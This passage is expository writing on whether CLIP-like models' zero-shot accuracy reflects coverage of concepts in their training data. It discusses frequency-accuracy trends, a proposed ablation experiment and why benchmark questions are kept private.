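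The strongest test of the coverage reading is whether accuracy rises with the amount of relevant training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data (2024)* counted how often each concept occurs in the training sets of CLIP-like models and compared the counts with zero-shot accuracy. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count, so if going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds five points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about five more. Accuracy was much lower on average for concepts that never occurred. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, so the trend alone doesn't prove that coverage is the cause, but CLIP's trouble with MNIST also supports the coverage reading.

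The two image studies are compatible, because a model may need many pictures of herons to recognise herons without needing any that resemble the test pictures. Neither study removed a whole kind of question from the training data, which a claim of strong transfer would require. A researcher could delete every caption that states a number, train the model again, and test whether it can still count from a description. This requires open training data and a second full training run. Testers of closed models can only invent tasks, which stop being new once they are public and later models train on them. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions for that reason.
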